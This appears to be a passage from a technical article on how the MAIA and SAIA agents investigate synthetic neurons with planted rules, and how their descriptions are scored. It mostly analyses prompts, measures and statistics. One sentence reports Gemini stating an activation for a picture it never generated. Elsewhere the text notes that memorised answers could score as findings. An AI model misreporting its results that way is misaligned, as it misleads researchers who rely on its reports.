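| Bench | wooden | beach |
| Vase | with flowers | home |
| Apron | woman | kitchen |

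An AND model has a conjunctive condition, so it returns the full score only if both attributes are present. An OR model returns the full score if at least one is. Li and colleagues don't give a separate formula for these models, but the natural extension of the single-attribute rule is to return O when the combined condition holds and (1 − α) × O when it doesn't. For a bench that Grounding DINO scores at 0.8, with α = 0.9, this gives:

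| Picture of a bench | Wooden AND beach | Wooden OR beach |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, in a park | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Metal, in a park | 0.08 | 0.08 |

This AND is symmetric in the two attributes, unlike MAIA's A|B. Wood and beach determine only whether the unit responds, and the bench determines how strongly. The OR also avoids the odd behaviour of MAIA's disjunctive units. A wooden bench scores 0.8 both in the park and on the beach, so the extra attribute doesn't change the score. SigLIP contributes only a yes or a no, so there is no second score to average.

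The two kinds of OR also pose different problems for an agent. MAIA's "dog or car" unit responds to two separate objects, and the agent has to discover both. An OR model in the SAIA benchmark responds only when its target is present, as in "bench AND (wooden OR beach)". The target is already known, so the agent can search only pictures of benches, which should make the task easier. Even so, SAIA found both attributes in only one of the five OR models, compared with four of the five AND models.

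Using the same five combinations for both rules makes this comparison cleaner, because the objects and attributes don't change. But with five models in each group, one model shifts the result by 20 percentage points. The attributes also tend to appear together in ordinary photographs, since aprons are common in kitchens, most buses are in cities, and men in ties are often in offices. To separate the attributes, an agent needs unusual pictures, such as a red bus in a desert.

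### No planted negation

Neither benchmark includes a unit that responds to A unless B is present, although researchers can use such rules to describe real neurons. Mu and Andreas allowed NOT in their logical forms in 2020, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* still uses AND NOT.

The reversed demographic models come closest to negation. If an attribute detector sorts every face as male or female, then "with a man" and "not with a woman" agree on any picture with one face. They differ on a picture with no face, such as an apron on a hook, which satisfies only "not with a woman". The reversed apron detector requires a man, so its condition is still positive.

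A negated unit would be easy to build with the same parts. Li and colleagues note that their method can pair any object with any condition, and swapping the last two outcomes of their formula would turn the condition into a negative one. With α = 0.9 and a dog that scores 0.8, a "dog, unless there is a leash" model would behave like this:

| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Dog alone | 0.80 |
| Leash alone | random, 0 to 0.1 |
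| Dog and leash | 0.08 |
| Neither | random, 0 to 0.1 |

Such a model would test whether an agent can recognise genuine suppression. In the current sets, adding a planted concept to a picture can lower a unit's activation only in MAIA's disjunctive units. "Suppression" is the wrong answer there because the drop comes from averaging.

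## How an agent investigates a synthetic neuron

An agent investigating a synthetic neuron doesn't see the neuron's rule. It can only choose pictures, run the neuron on them and look at the results, so to confirm the leash condition in "dog, given a leash", it has to think of trying a dog without a leash. The main difference between MAIA and SAIA is that MAIA stops when it is confident in its answer, whereas SAIA stops only after its answer passes a test on new pictures.

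### What MAIA starts with

Rott Shaham and colleagues built MAIA on GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. For each neuron, GPT-4V receives a programming manual and a task. The manual documents the `system` object, which runs the neuron, and six tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | returns the neuron's 15 top images, with activations and highlighted regions |
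| `text2image` | generates pictures from text, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| `edit_images` | generates a picture from text and then changes it as instructed, using InstructPix2Pix |
| `describe_images` | describes the highlighted region of each picture |
| `summarize_images` | describes what the highlighted regions of several pictures have in common |
| `log_experiment` | saves results for later rounds |

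A new instance of GPT-4V describes and summarizes the images. It has no access to the earlier experiments, so MAIA's current hypothesis can't influence its descriptions or summaries.

The agent's task is to describe the visual concepts that activate the neuron most. In the prompt, it is warned that a neuron may respond to something very specific, something general or several unrelated things, and is asked to test for all of these.

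### The experiment loop

MAIA often begins with the exemplars, although the prompt doesn't require it to. It notes what the pictures have in common and writes a numbered list of hypotheses at different levels of detail. If the exemplars show terriers on lawns, the list might include "terriers", "dogs", "pets outdoors", and "dogs or grass".

MAIA then writes a Python function to test the list. Here is an invented example for the "dog, given a leash" unit:

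```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a dog on a leash on a gravel path",
               "a dog without a leash on a gravel path",
               "a leash lying on a gravel path",
               "an empty gravel path"]
    pictures = tools.text2image(prompts)
    scores, masked = system.neuron(pictures)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, prompts)
    tools.log_experiment(scores, masked, prompts, notes)
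```

MAIA's software runs the function and sends the results back to GPT-4V, which revises its hypotheses and writes the next experiment. MAIA can't use results in later rounds unless it has logged them. Its experiments on real neurons included comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and adding antelope horns to a horse. Once MAIA is confident, it writes a longer description and one or more short labels, and the run ends.

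Rott Shaham and colleagues also had eight interpretability researchers investigate a quarter of the neurons with the same prompt and tools as the agent. The researchers needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for the difficult ones.

The exemplars and the generated pictures complement each other. Exemplars give the agent a starting point, which the agents in FIND often lacked, and generated pictures let it test separately things that usually appear together. When Rott Shaham and colleagues removed either source in tests on real neurons, MAIA's descriptions still worked but predicted activations less well on average.

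The loop also depends heavily on the language model. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two alternatives to GPT-4V, LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both understood the task and wrote experiments, but they tended to describe the returned pictures instead of revising their hypotheses. They also copied the manual's sample experiment, a dog standing on grass, instead of designing their own. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated.

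These were early 2024 models, and researchers have since adapted the loop to others. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened MAIA prompt for models that run on local hardware and can take in less text at once. Each block of code is limited to one to three prompts or edits, and the agent must conclude after 25 rounds.

### Four pictures for "dog, given a leash"

This unit responds only when both objects are present, so all its exemplars should contain a dog and a leash, with the dog highlighted. An agent might reasonably start with "dogs", "dogs outdoors" and "dogs on leashes".

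The four pictures in the code above separate the main possibilities. The table assumes that the generator follows the prompts and that Grounding DINO scores the leashed dog at 0.8:

| Picture | Unit's response | Hypotheses that the activation rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with a leash | 0.8, dog highlighted | none of the ones discussed here |
| Dog without a leash | no detection | dogs; dogs or leashes; gravel paths |
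| Leash without a dog | no detection | leashes; dogs or leashes; gravel paths |
| Neither | no detection | gravel paths |

The activations still fit the reversed unit and the symmetric one, but the mask rules those out, because both would have highlighted the leash.

An agent that uses the mask from the start needs fewer pictures. In the picture of the leashed dog, the mask highlights only the dog, which counts against every hypothesis in which the unit detects leashes. That leaves "dogs" and "dogs under some condition", and the picture of the dog without a leash decides between them. The picture of the empty path adds nothing in this case, but if the dog without a leash had activated the unit, the agent would have needed it to check whether the path was responsible.

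These pictures don't rule out every other condition. Leashed dogs usually wear collars, and a person is often holding the leash. If the leashless dog also lacks a collar and an owner, the unit might depend on either of those. A dog with a collar and an owner but no leash would be a better comparison. The agent should also repeat the test, because the generator may add a leash that wasn't in the prompt or the detector may miss a dog.

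Editing can keep the rest of the picture the same, but leashes are hard to edit out. Rott Shaham and colleagues tell MAIA to phrase edits as replacements or changes, not removals, because the editing model handles removals badly. Replacing the leash with a ribbon might not help, since Grounding DINO could detect the ribbon as a leash. Generating a dog without a leash and then editing one in would be safer. If the unit goes from no detection to 0.8, the leash is very likely the cause.

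### How the mask can hide the leash

The mask that helps an agent identify the unit can also hide the condition that a leash be present, because it darkens most of the leash. When MAIA runs `summarize_images` on the exemplars, the tool focuses on the highlighted regions, so it will probably answer "dogs" even though every exemplar contains a leash.

This is an inference from how the interface works, and Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report how often it happened. It may not always happen, because the darkening is only partial and GPT-4V may still make out the leash. The end of the leash also overlaps the dog's neck, where the widened mask may leave some of it visible. A condition in the background, such as the sky in "bridge, given sky", is less likely to show up this way.

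Generated pictures are less affected because they come with their prompts. If the prompt specified a dog on a leash, MAIA can infer that the picture should contain a leash, however dark that part is. In the manual's sample code, the exemplars have titles such as "dataset exemplar 0", which don't describe their content. So the condition is hardest to notice in the exemplars, which MAIA usually uses to generate its first hypotheses.

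MAIA also tends to call the describing tools when earlier hypotheses have failed or when the pictures contain complicated combinations. That could happen just after a picture of a dog without a leash fails to activate the unit. MAIA would then need information about what else was in the pictures that did activate it, but the tools would describe mainly the dogs. The original pictures, without masks, would help more.

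### The instruction to list concepts with "OR"

Rott Shaham and colleagues prompt MAIA to name every concept a neuron responds to and to join them with "OR" in the final description. The prompt includes "dogs OR cars OR birds" as a sample hypothesis. This should help with the disjunctive units, because an agent that has found trucks has a reason to keep looking for something unrelated and a format for reporting trains if it finds them.

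The sample in the prompt happens to include the correct answer for the "dog or car" unit. A model that copied the prompt's examples, as LLaVA-Next and Gemini did, could test dogs and cars without working out that they were worth testing. The human experts saw the same prompt, so they had the same hint. MILAN did not get the hint because it works only from exemplars.

The prompt has no equivalent instruction for context-gated units, such as "state any condition that must also hold". It does include an instruction to give specific descriptions, such as "dogs running on the grass" instead of just "dog". Its sample labels include "grass surrounding animals" and "wheels on cars", which are close to the planted "grass, given a dog" and "wheel, given a racecar". An agent that follows these examples may well mention an object's context. But it might mention the grass under a dog because it is in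 the picture, without having checked that the unit's response depends on it.

### The instruction to update only on higher activations

MAIA's prompt also includes the instruction "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." One plausible purpose is to keep the agent from revising its hypotheses because of noise, since real neurons often respond weakly to many kinds of images. The instruction also fits the task of finding what activates the neuron *most*.

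The instruction could mislead MAIA when a unit has two concepts. Suppose the "dog or car" unit returns 0.8 for a dog and then 0.5 for a car. If MAIA follows the instruction literally, it will keep "dogs" as its hypothesis. But 0.5 is strong evidence that the unit also responds to cars, because a synthetic unit returns no detection for most unrelated objects. MAIA should compare the car's score with the results for those objects, not with the dog's score.

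The instruction could cause a similar problem with context-gated units. For a unit selective for "dog, given a leash", the most useful result is that a dog without a leash produces no response. That result doesn't exceed any earlier activation, so an agent that followed the instruction strictly would keep the hypothesis "dogs" even after seeing evidence against it.

The log can have a similar effect. If the exemplar tool has set an activation threshold, the log adds an instruction to keep experimenting whenever new pictures score below it. The extra experiments may be useful, but the agent might take the instruction to mean that the car was a failed attempt.

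It is unclear how much harm the sentence did. Elsewhere in the prompt, Rott Shaham and colleagues ask MAIA to draw conclusions from the data and to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, which requires using low activations. GPT-4V may have followed those instructions instead. Their published comparisons vary MAIA's tools but don't include a version without the sentence.

Neither the system prompt in *AnyBottle* nor SAIA's prompt contains the restriction. The *AnyBottle* prompt instructs the agent to update its hypotheses after seeing results. SAIA's prompt instructs the agent to look for features that lower a score as well as features that raise it, so a low score counts as a finding.

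### What SAIA changes

Li and colleagues based SAIA on MAIA's interface and replaced GPT-4V with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can write several blocks of code in one experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones. It can also edit any picture it already has, including an exemplar, whereas MAIA's editing tool has to generate a new picture first. To test a planted "red bus" model, SAIA could take the highest-scoring photograph of a bus and change only the bus's colour. The models in its benchmark return unmasked pictures, so SAIA can see conditions that a mask might darken.

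SAIA's prompt lists kinds of bias to consider, among them the setting of the object and the demographics of the people in the picture. Those two kinds cover 100 of the benchmark's 131 models. The other 31 depend on colour or material, and one of the prompt's two sample answers describes a dog classifier that prefers white dogs. The prompt therefore gives SAIA a good indication of the sort of answer to look for. An auditor of a real classifier could supply the same list, but the results don't show how well SAIA would do without one.

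### Self-evaluation and reflection

When SAIA has reached a conclusion, it goes through a self-evaluation step:

1. A separate language model receives the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 include the target object, but only the first ten include the attribute that SAIA thinks matters.
2. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under investigation scores them.
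3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops and returns its conclusion. Otherwise it reflects on the results and starts another round of experiments.

This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so SAIA can also do it with a real classifier. Li and colleagues are inconsistent about which models they used. In the main text, they say Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and Flux generated the images, but in the appendix they say GPT-4o wrote the prompts and mark DALL·E 3 as the generator used for evaluation.

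Suppose SAIA is investigating the bird detector that prefers beaches and concludes that it prefers birds near water. Three of the ten pictures that should score high show beaches, and the other seven show lakes and rivers. If Grounding DINO scores every bird at 0.8, the group averages are:

| Conclusion | α = 0.9: high group, low group | Gap | α = 0.5: high group, low group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
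| Birds near water | 0.30, 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.52, 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Birds on beaches | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.40 |

Li and colleagues set the threshold for the gap empirically. In this example, a threshold of 0.3 would work at both strengths, but a threshold of 0.2 would lead SAIA to accept "birds near water" at α = 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 would lead it to reject even the correct conclusion at α = 0.5 and keep experimenting. A single threshold is therefore hard to choose when the agent doesn't know how strong the effect is.

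If the gap is too small, SAIA receives the 20 generated pictures and ten exemplars. Each picture has a score and a rating of high, moderate or low, and the generated ones also have their prompts. The reflection prompt presents the conclusion as the work of "a fellow scientist", perhaps to make SAIA less likely to defend it. SAIA then has to group the high-scoring pictures from both sets and identify what they share. In the bird example, the three beach pictures would stand out from the lakes and rivers, which would give SAIA a better hypothesis for the next round.

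Li and colleagues describe how SAIA revised its explanation of a teddy bear detector. SAIA first concluded that the detector responded most strongly to teddy bears in educational settings. In the self-evaluation, pictures of children interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA pursued that explanation instead.

SAIA runs up to ten rounds, each with experiments followed by self-evaluation, but it usually stops after two to four. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour, which is typically the most recent. A conclusion that passes predicts the scores of those 20 pictures reasonably well but may still be incomplete.

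### Cost and time

Li and colleagues estimate that ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes. They ran everything except the commercial language models on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A typical run of two to four rounds would take 20 to 80 minutes and cost roughly $0.60 to $1.20, if every round costs the same. At that rate, one pass over the 130 models would cost around $80 to $160 and take two to seven days on one graphics card.

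*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports comparable costs for running MAIA on real neurons with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. These totals include repeat runs for about 10 ResNet neurons and 20 transformer neurons for which MAIA's first attempt produced no description. At these prices, describing every neuron in a 40,000-neuron vision model would cost at least $26,000.

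## How an agent's description is compared with the planted one

MAIA and SAIA both finish a run with a written description, such as "dogs on leashes". Scoring it takes some care even when the correct answer is known, because a correct description can use different words from the planted label and an incorrect one can be partly right. The researchers who built the two agents used four measures:

| Measure | Used with | Result |
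|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) | MAIA and SAIA | how often a judge prefers one method's description to another's |
| Pooled predictive test | MAIA | average activation on the pictures that fit a description best and least |
| Predictiveness score | SAIA | share of 20 pictures whose high or low score the description predicts |
| Count of named attributes | SAIA's two-attribute models | neither, one or both |

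None of these is a plain measure of text similarity, which can be misleading. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compares several methods by how closely their descriptions of real neurons resemble the human ones in MILANNOTATIONS, the collection that also supplied MAIA's planted concepts. Labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than any of the methods. The paper suggests this is because the human descriptions are noisy and often disagree, which favours generic answers. A planted label doesn't have this noise, but similarity could still mislead, since "dogs with leashes" and "dogs without leashes" share most of their words but describe opposite rules.

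### Choosing the closer description

In MAIA's two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw the planted label and two descriptions from different methods, and picked the description that matched the label better. For the "tail" unit, for example, one description was about fluffy animal tails and the other about circular objects and animals. Ten workers judged each pair and were paid $0.10 per judgment. Rott Shaham and colleagues accepted only workers in the US with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more.

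Oikarinen and colleagues object to grading descriptions of real neurons against a single "correct" text, but planted units largely avoid this problem.

The main weakness of 2AFC is that it picks a winner even when both descriptions are wrong. Suppose the planted rule is "dog OR instrument", one method answers "dogs" and the other answers "furry animals". All ten workers would probably choose "dogs", so the first method would win every judgment despite missing instruments. If both methods answered correctly, the workers would still have to pick one, perhaps because of its wording. A preference rate therefore depends on the competitor and doesn't measure how many descriptions were right.

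The MAIA results are also less precise than suggested by the 95% margins that Rott Shaham and colleagues report, which are between ±0.0004 and ±0.001. Human experts described only a quarter of the 85 units, or about 21. If each unit contributed one pair, with ten judgments per pair, a comparison with the experts uses roughly 210 judgments. For a nearly even split, the usual formula gives a margin of about ±0.07, which is probably still too narrow because judgments of the same pair aren't independent.

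Li and colleagues replaced the workers with GPT-4, which received the planted description and two candidates and had to choose the one closer in meaning. They repeated each comparison ten times, which reduces the effect of randomness in GPT-4's answers but can't correct a mistake it makes consistently. For example, GPT-4 may well give the same answer every time on whether "professional settings" is close enough to "office", a question on which ten workers might disagree.

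A judge could instead match each description to a list of possible answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, GPT-5 received an agent's explanation of a language-model component and had to pick the matching human explanation from all those published for the same circuit (a group of components that work together on a task). The same approach would work for MAIA's units. Eight of them involve dogs, and a judge with the full list should match the answer "dogs" to the plain "dog" unit. That answer would then be marked wrong if the unit were actually "dog OR instrument". The resulting accuracy wouldn't depend on a competitor.

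### Pooling the test pictures

The other way to grade a description is to use it to predict activations. MAIA's predictive test compares the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert in four steps:

1. For each description, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated, neutral pictures. The three descriptions together give 42 prompts.
2. Another instance of GPT-4 looks at the whole pool and picks the seven prompts that fit each description best and the seven that fit it least.
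3. An image generator produces the pictures and the unit returns its activations.
4. Each description gets two averages, one for its best-fitting pictures and one for its least-fitting pictures. A good description has a high first average and a low second one.

The pool matters most when a description is incomplete. Suppose three methods have described the "dog OR instrument" unit, and GPT-4 has written these prompts:

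| Description | Pictures that should activate the unit | Neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 7 dogs | 7 |
| Furry animals | 3 dogs, 4 other animals | 7 |
| Dogs or musical instruments | 4 dogs, 3 instruments | 7 |

Suppose the unit returns 0.8 for every dog, 0.7 for every instrument, and zero when it detects neither. If each description were tested only on its own pictures, "dogs" would average 0.8 on the pictures expected to activate the unit and zero on the rest. The complete description, "dogs or instruments", would average 0.76 and zero, so it would score slightly worse than "dogs", which misses half of the rule.

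With the pool, GPT-4 may choose the instrument pictures as poor fits for "dogs". If it chooses all three, the average for the pictures that fit "dogs" least rises from zero to 0.3, which shows that the unit responds to something else. The corresponding average for the complete description stays at zero because the instruments fit that description well, so GPT-4 doesn't choose them.

This doesn't always work, even when one method has found the instruments. The pool contains 24 pictures without animals, and a guitar fits "dogs" as poorly as a red bus. If GPT-4 picked seven of the 24 at random, about a third of the time it would pick no instruments and the omission would stay hidden. The average for the best-fitting pictures never reveals the omission, because only pictures of dogs are matched with "dogs".

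If none of the methods proposes instruments, the pool won't contain any unless GPT-4 happens to include one in a neutral prompt. Without instruments in the pool, the description "dogs" would get a perfect result. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly distinguishes between methods and is informative only if the methods lead to relevant prompts. The problem is worse for the three-quarters of units that no human expert described, because only MAIA and MILAN could have found the second concept.

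For context-gated units, pooling can instead make a missing condition less obvious, though it still shows in the score. Suppose the planted rule is "dog, given a leash", the description is "dogs", and one of its seven dog pictures includes a leash. The description averages only 0.11 on its own pictures. If another method answers "dogs on leashes", the pool gains seven leashed dogs, all of which also fit "dogs". Seven pictures chosen at random from the 14 would include four leashed dogs on average, and the score would rise to 0.46.

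The averages can't be compared between units either. A perfect description of a whisker detector may score lower than a vague description of a dog detector if Grounding DINO gives whiskers lower scores than dogs.

### Sanity checks on prediction measures

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues classify MAIA's predictive test as a close variant of mean activation difference, which is

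(average activation on pictures with the concept) − (average activation on pictures without it).

Oikarinen and colleagues test this measure and 17 others by introducing errors into a correct set of labels. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test adds the concept's label to random pictures until about twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests. A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

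When Oikarinen and colleagues tested mean activation difference on real neurons, the score fell for over 99% of them when labels were added but for only 60% when labels were deleted. In their terms, the description "dogs" is too specific for a neuron that responds to "dog OR instrument" and too general for one that responds to "dog, given a leash". A measure of this type should therefore be better at detecting that the description omits the leash than that it omits the instruments.

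These percentages don't carry over directly to MAIA's test, because the failures come mostly from rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures contain a concept, and a neuron returns 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The mean activation difference is 1. If half of the concept's labels are removed, the five unlabelled pictures are averaged with thousands of others, and the difference is still 0.9995. MAIA's test compares two sets of seven pictures, so a single unexpected activation has a large effect.

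A small, balanced set of pictures doesn't help if the decisive picture is missing. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated test pictures have incomplete labels, because a picture is labeled as containing a concept only if its prompt included that concept. Researchers who use such pictures tend to choose measures that ignore missing labels, but these measures also fail to detect descriptions that are too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest adding a test on existing pictures or having another model label all the pictures.

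Planted units allow a simpler solution, because researchers can write the test prompts from the planted rule. For "dog OR instrument", they could use seven pictures of dogs, seven of instruments and 14 of other things, whatever descriptions the methods proposed. The description "dogs" would then cover only half of the pictures that activate the unit. Neither Rott Shaham and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a test.

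### Ten pictures expected high and ten expected low

SAIA's predictiveness score also uses pictures generated from the description under test. According to the description, ten should get a high score from the model and ten a low one. Li and colleagues use a threshold to label each actual score "high" or "low". The predictiveness score is the share of the 20 pictures whose label matches the prediction.

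A description unrelated to the model's behaviour should score about 0.5. If a proportion p of the pictures score high in both groups, the description is correct for 10p pictures in one group and 10(1 − p) in the other, which is always ten out of 20. A score well below 0.5 suggests the description has the preference backwards, as might happen if an agent assumed the reversed apron detector prefers women.

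Even a perfect description may score below 1. At α = 0.5, a clear bird in a forest can outscore a blurry bird on a beach, and then no threshold classifies both correctly. Li and colleagues therefore also score the planted description and use the result as the upper limit. An agent's score is more informative when compared with this limit than with 1.

The low group makes this a harder test than MAIA's. MAIA's neutral pictures can show anything, so a description of a bird detector only has to separate birds from unrelated things such as buses. If the pictures here follow the pattern of SAIA's self-evaluation, all 20 show birds and differ in the attribute that the agent named. The test can still miss an attribute that the agent didn't name. For example, if an agent describes "wooden OR beach" as "wooden benches", the description loses points only if some of the non-wooden benches are on a beach.

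The score also closely resembles the self-evaluation that determines when SAIA stops, so some of SAIA's advantage over an agent without that step is expected. Li and colleagues partly address this with a baseline that runs ten MAIA-style agents and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness score. The 2AFC test is a useful second check because its judge compares the description with the planted rule, which SAIA never sees.

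### Counting the planted attributes

For the ten models with two planted attributes, Li and colleagues report how often the agent named neither attribute, one or both. This is the most direct measure of recovery in either paper because it doesn't depend on a competing description or on which pictures a generator produced, and it separates half-right answers from complete ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report this count for MAIA's 24 disjunctive and 19 context-gated units, although they could easily produce one from the planted labels.

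Someone still has to decide what counts as naming an attribute. For the bench detector with "wooden OR beach", SAIA concluded that the model responded more strongly to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Park benches are often wooden and a beach is a natural setting, so a generous reader might give credit for both. Li and colleagues instead say the agent found attributes that merely accompany the planted ones. They don't give a rule for such cases, and with only five models in a group, one decision can noticeably affect the group's result.

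Counting attributes also ignores how the description connects them. "Wooden benches on beaches" would get full marks for the OR model because it names both attributes, even though it describes the AND model. An answer that listed ten possible attributes would also get full marks if the right two were among them. A stricter count would record the connecting word and any incorrect attributes.

### Guesses that score as findings

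All four measures grade only the final description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* identifies this as a general problem, because an agent that ran careful experiments and one that guessed get the same score for the same answer. Planting the rule doesn't prevent guessing. Memorisation could also become a problem, because the MAIA and SAIA papers list their planted units and a newer language model may have seen the answers in training.

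The same paper describes an experiment that could help. The agent's language model had memorised the circuit it was studying, so the researchers mixed randomly shuffled values into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mix, which suggests that it wasn't relying on memory alone. Researchers could do the same with a planted unit by shuffling its activations among the pictures. If an agent still reported that an apron detector prefers women, its answer probably came from the stereotype rather than the experiments.

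## Which kinds of selectivity agents recover

The published results suggest that agents can often find a single planted attribute. They reveal much less about compound rules. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA in 2024, running on GPT-4V, and give one overall score for all their synthetic neurons. Li and colleagues tested SAIA in 2025, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report models with one planted attribute separately from models with two:

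| Planted selectivity | Agent | Units | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | MAIA | 45 | part of the overall score only |
| Disjunctive: either of two concepts | MAIA | 24 | part of the overall score only |
| Context-gated: one concept, given another | MAIA | 19 | part of the overall score only |
| One attribute of a known object | SAIA | 130 | score curves and preference rates |
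| Two attributes of a known object, joined by AND | SAIA | 5 | both attributes named for 4 models |
| Two attributes of a known object, joined by OR | SAIA | 5 | both attributes named for 1 model |

The MAIA counts come from the list of 88 units in the paper's appendix, although the text gives the total as 85.

### MAIA on all its synthetic neurons

In the forced-choice test, workers preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to a human expert's in 53%. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%. The experts described a quarter of the units, with one expert per unit.

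The printed margins of error are far too narrow, so the table below gives 95% intervals calculated in two ways. Both calculations assume one pair of descriptions per unit and ten judgments per pair, which gives 850 judgments for the full set and about 210 for the experts' roughly 21 units. The first treats all judgments as independent. The second assumes that the ten workers always agreed about a pair, so each unit counts only once. The correct interval is probably between the two.

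| Comparison | Preference rate | Interval if all judgments are independent | Interval if each unit counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA over MILAN | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| MAIA over experts | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| Experts over MILAN | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.94 |

MAIA and the experts both keep their advantage over MILAN under either assumption. But even under the more generous one, the results are compatible with a small advantage for either MAIA or the experts. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that the workers slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the experts', which is true of this sample but doesn't show that MAIA describes such units better than experts do.

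The three win rates also don't fit a simple model in which each method's descriptions have a fixed quality and the odds of winning a comparison equal the ratio of the two qualities. MAIA beat MILAN in 73% of comparisons, which is odds of 2.7 to 1, and the experts beat MILAN in 83%, or 4.9 to 1. Under this model, MAIA would win about 36% of its comparisons with the experts, but it won 53%.

One possible reason for the mismatch is that the comparisons cover different units. MAIA was compared with MILAN on the whole set, but the experts were compared with both on only a quarter of it, where MAIA may have done unusually well. Workers may also have liked how MAIA words its descriptions. If each unit counts only once, the mismatch could also be chance, because the interval for MAIA against the experts is then wide enough to include 0.36.

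The predictive test gives a similar ranking. MAIA's descriptions predicted the synthetic neurons' activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'. Rott Shaham and colleagues show this in a chart, but their appendix table gives exact values only for real neurons. On real neurons, too, neither MAIA's nor the experts' descriptions were consistently better. With images chosen to match the descriptions, the average activation of ResNet-152 neurons was 4.15 for the experts' descriptions and 3.50 for MAIA's. For neurons in the CLIP image encoder, it was 3.29 for the experts' and 3.41 for MAIA's.

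### What one overall score leaves unknown

Rott Shaham and colleagues don't split either result by single-concept, disjunctive and context-gated units. The overall rate against MILAN is compatible with very different patterns. If the set had the same mix as the list in the appendix, each of these would give 0.73:

| Preference for MAIA on single-concept units | Preference for MAIA on compound units | Overall |
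|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

MAIA's experiments would give it no advantage over MILAN on compound units in the first case, and an advantage only on those units in the last. The last case seems unlikely because a single concept is easier to test, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

Even splitting the results by type of selectivity wouldn't show how many descriptions were complete, and it would reveal little about the experts because they described few units of each type. If the quarter of the units they described had the same mix as the full list, it included about 11 single-concept units, six disjunctive ones and five context-gated ones.

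These results don't show how often MAIA identifies both concepts for a "dog or instrument" neuron, or how often it mentions the leash for a "dog, given a leash" neuron.

### An indirect test of context dependence

Another experiment in the MAIA paper is relevant to hidden conditions, although it uses real neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against its own kind of background. The test pictures change these pairings, so a classifier that has learned to rely on the backgrounds makes mistakes.

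The researchers planted a misleading correlation in the data, but they didn't choose what any particular neuron would do. They picked 50 informative neurons from the last layer and had MAIA investigate each one. MAIA had to call a neuron "selective" if it responded to one breed in every setting, and "spurious" if it responded to several breeds or depended on something other than the dog. It called 22 neurons selective. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on those 22 and compared it with others:

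| Neurons used | Pictures used to choose or fit them | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (the original model) | misleading backgrounds | 73.1% |
| The 50 informative neurons | misleading backgrounds | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen at random | misleading backgrounds | 70.5% on average |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | misleading backgrounds | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | misleading backgrounds | 83.7% |
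| 22 chosen by the same statistical method | balanced backgrounds | 86.5% |

The random figure is an average over 100 draws, with a spread of about five percentage points, so MAIA's choice did much better than a random one usually would. It also did nearly as well as a method that had access to balanced pictures, which MAIA never saw.

This is reasonable evidence that MAIA can detect context dependence when it looks for it, but the task was easier than describing a context-gated unit. The prompt defined context dependence, listed the breeds and the five possible environments, and told MAIA to answer "spurious" when in doubt. MAIA only had to detect that something other than the breed mattered, whereas describing a unit as "dog, given a leash" would require it to name the leash.

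### One planted attribute

Li and colleagues ran SAIA on their 130 models at two strengths of reliance, strong (α = 0.9) and weaker (α = 0.5). They report the predictiveness score after each round of experiments.

At both strengths, the average score rose over the rounds and approached the ceiling, which is the score of the planted description. SAIA finished above all three comparison methods: a one-pass labeller that sees only exemplars, a MAIA-style agent, and an ensemble of ten such agents. The MAIA-style agents had the same tools and language model as SAIA, and repeated attempts without reflection didn't close the gap, so the difference comes from SAIA's self-evaluation and reflection.

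Scores were lower at α = 0.5, but the ceiling was lower too. Li and colleagues publish the results as curves without a table of values, and they don't report how many models were described correctly. An average near the ceiling could mean that nearly all the descriptions were almost right, or that most were exactly right and a few were useless.

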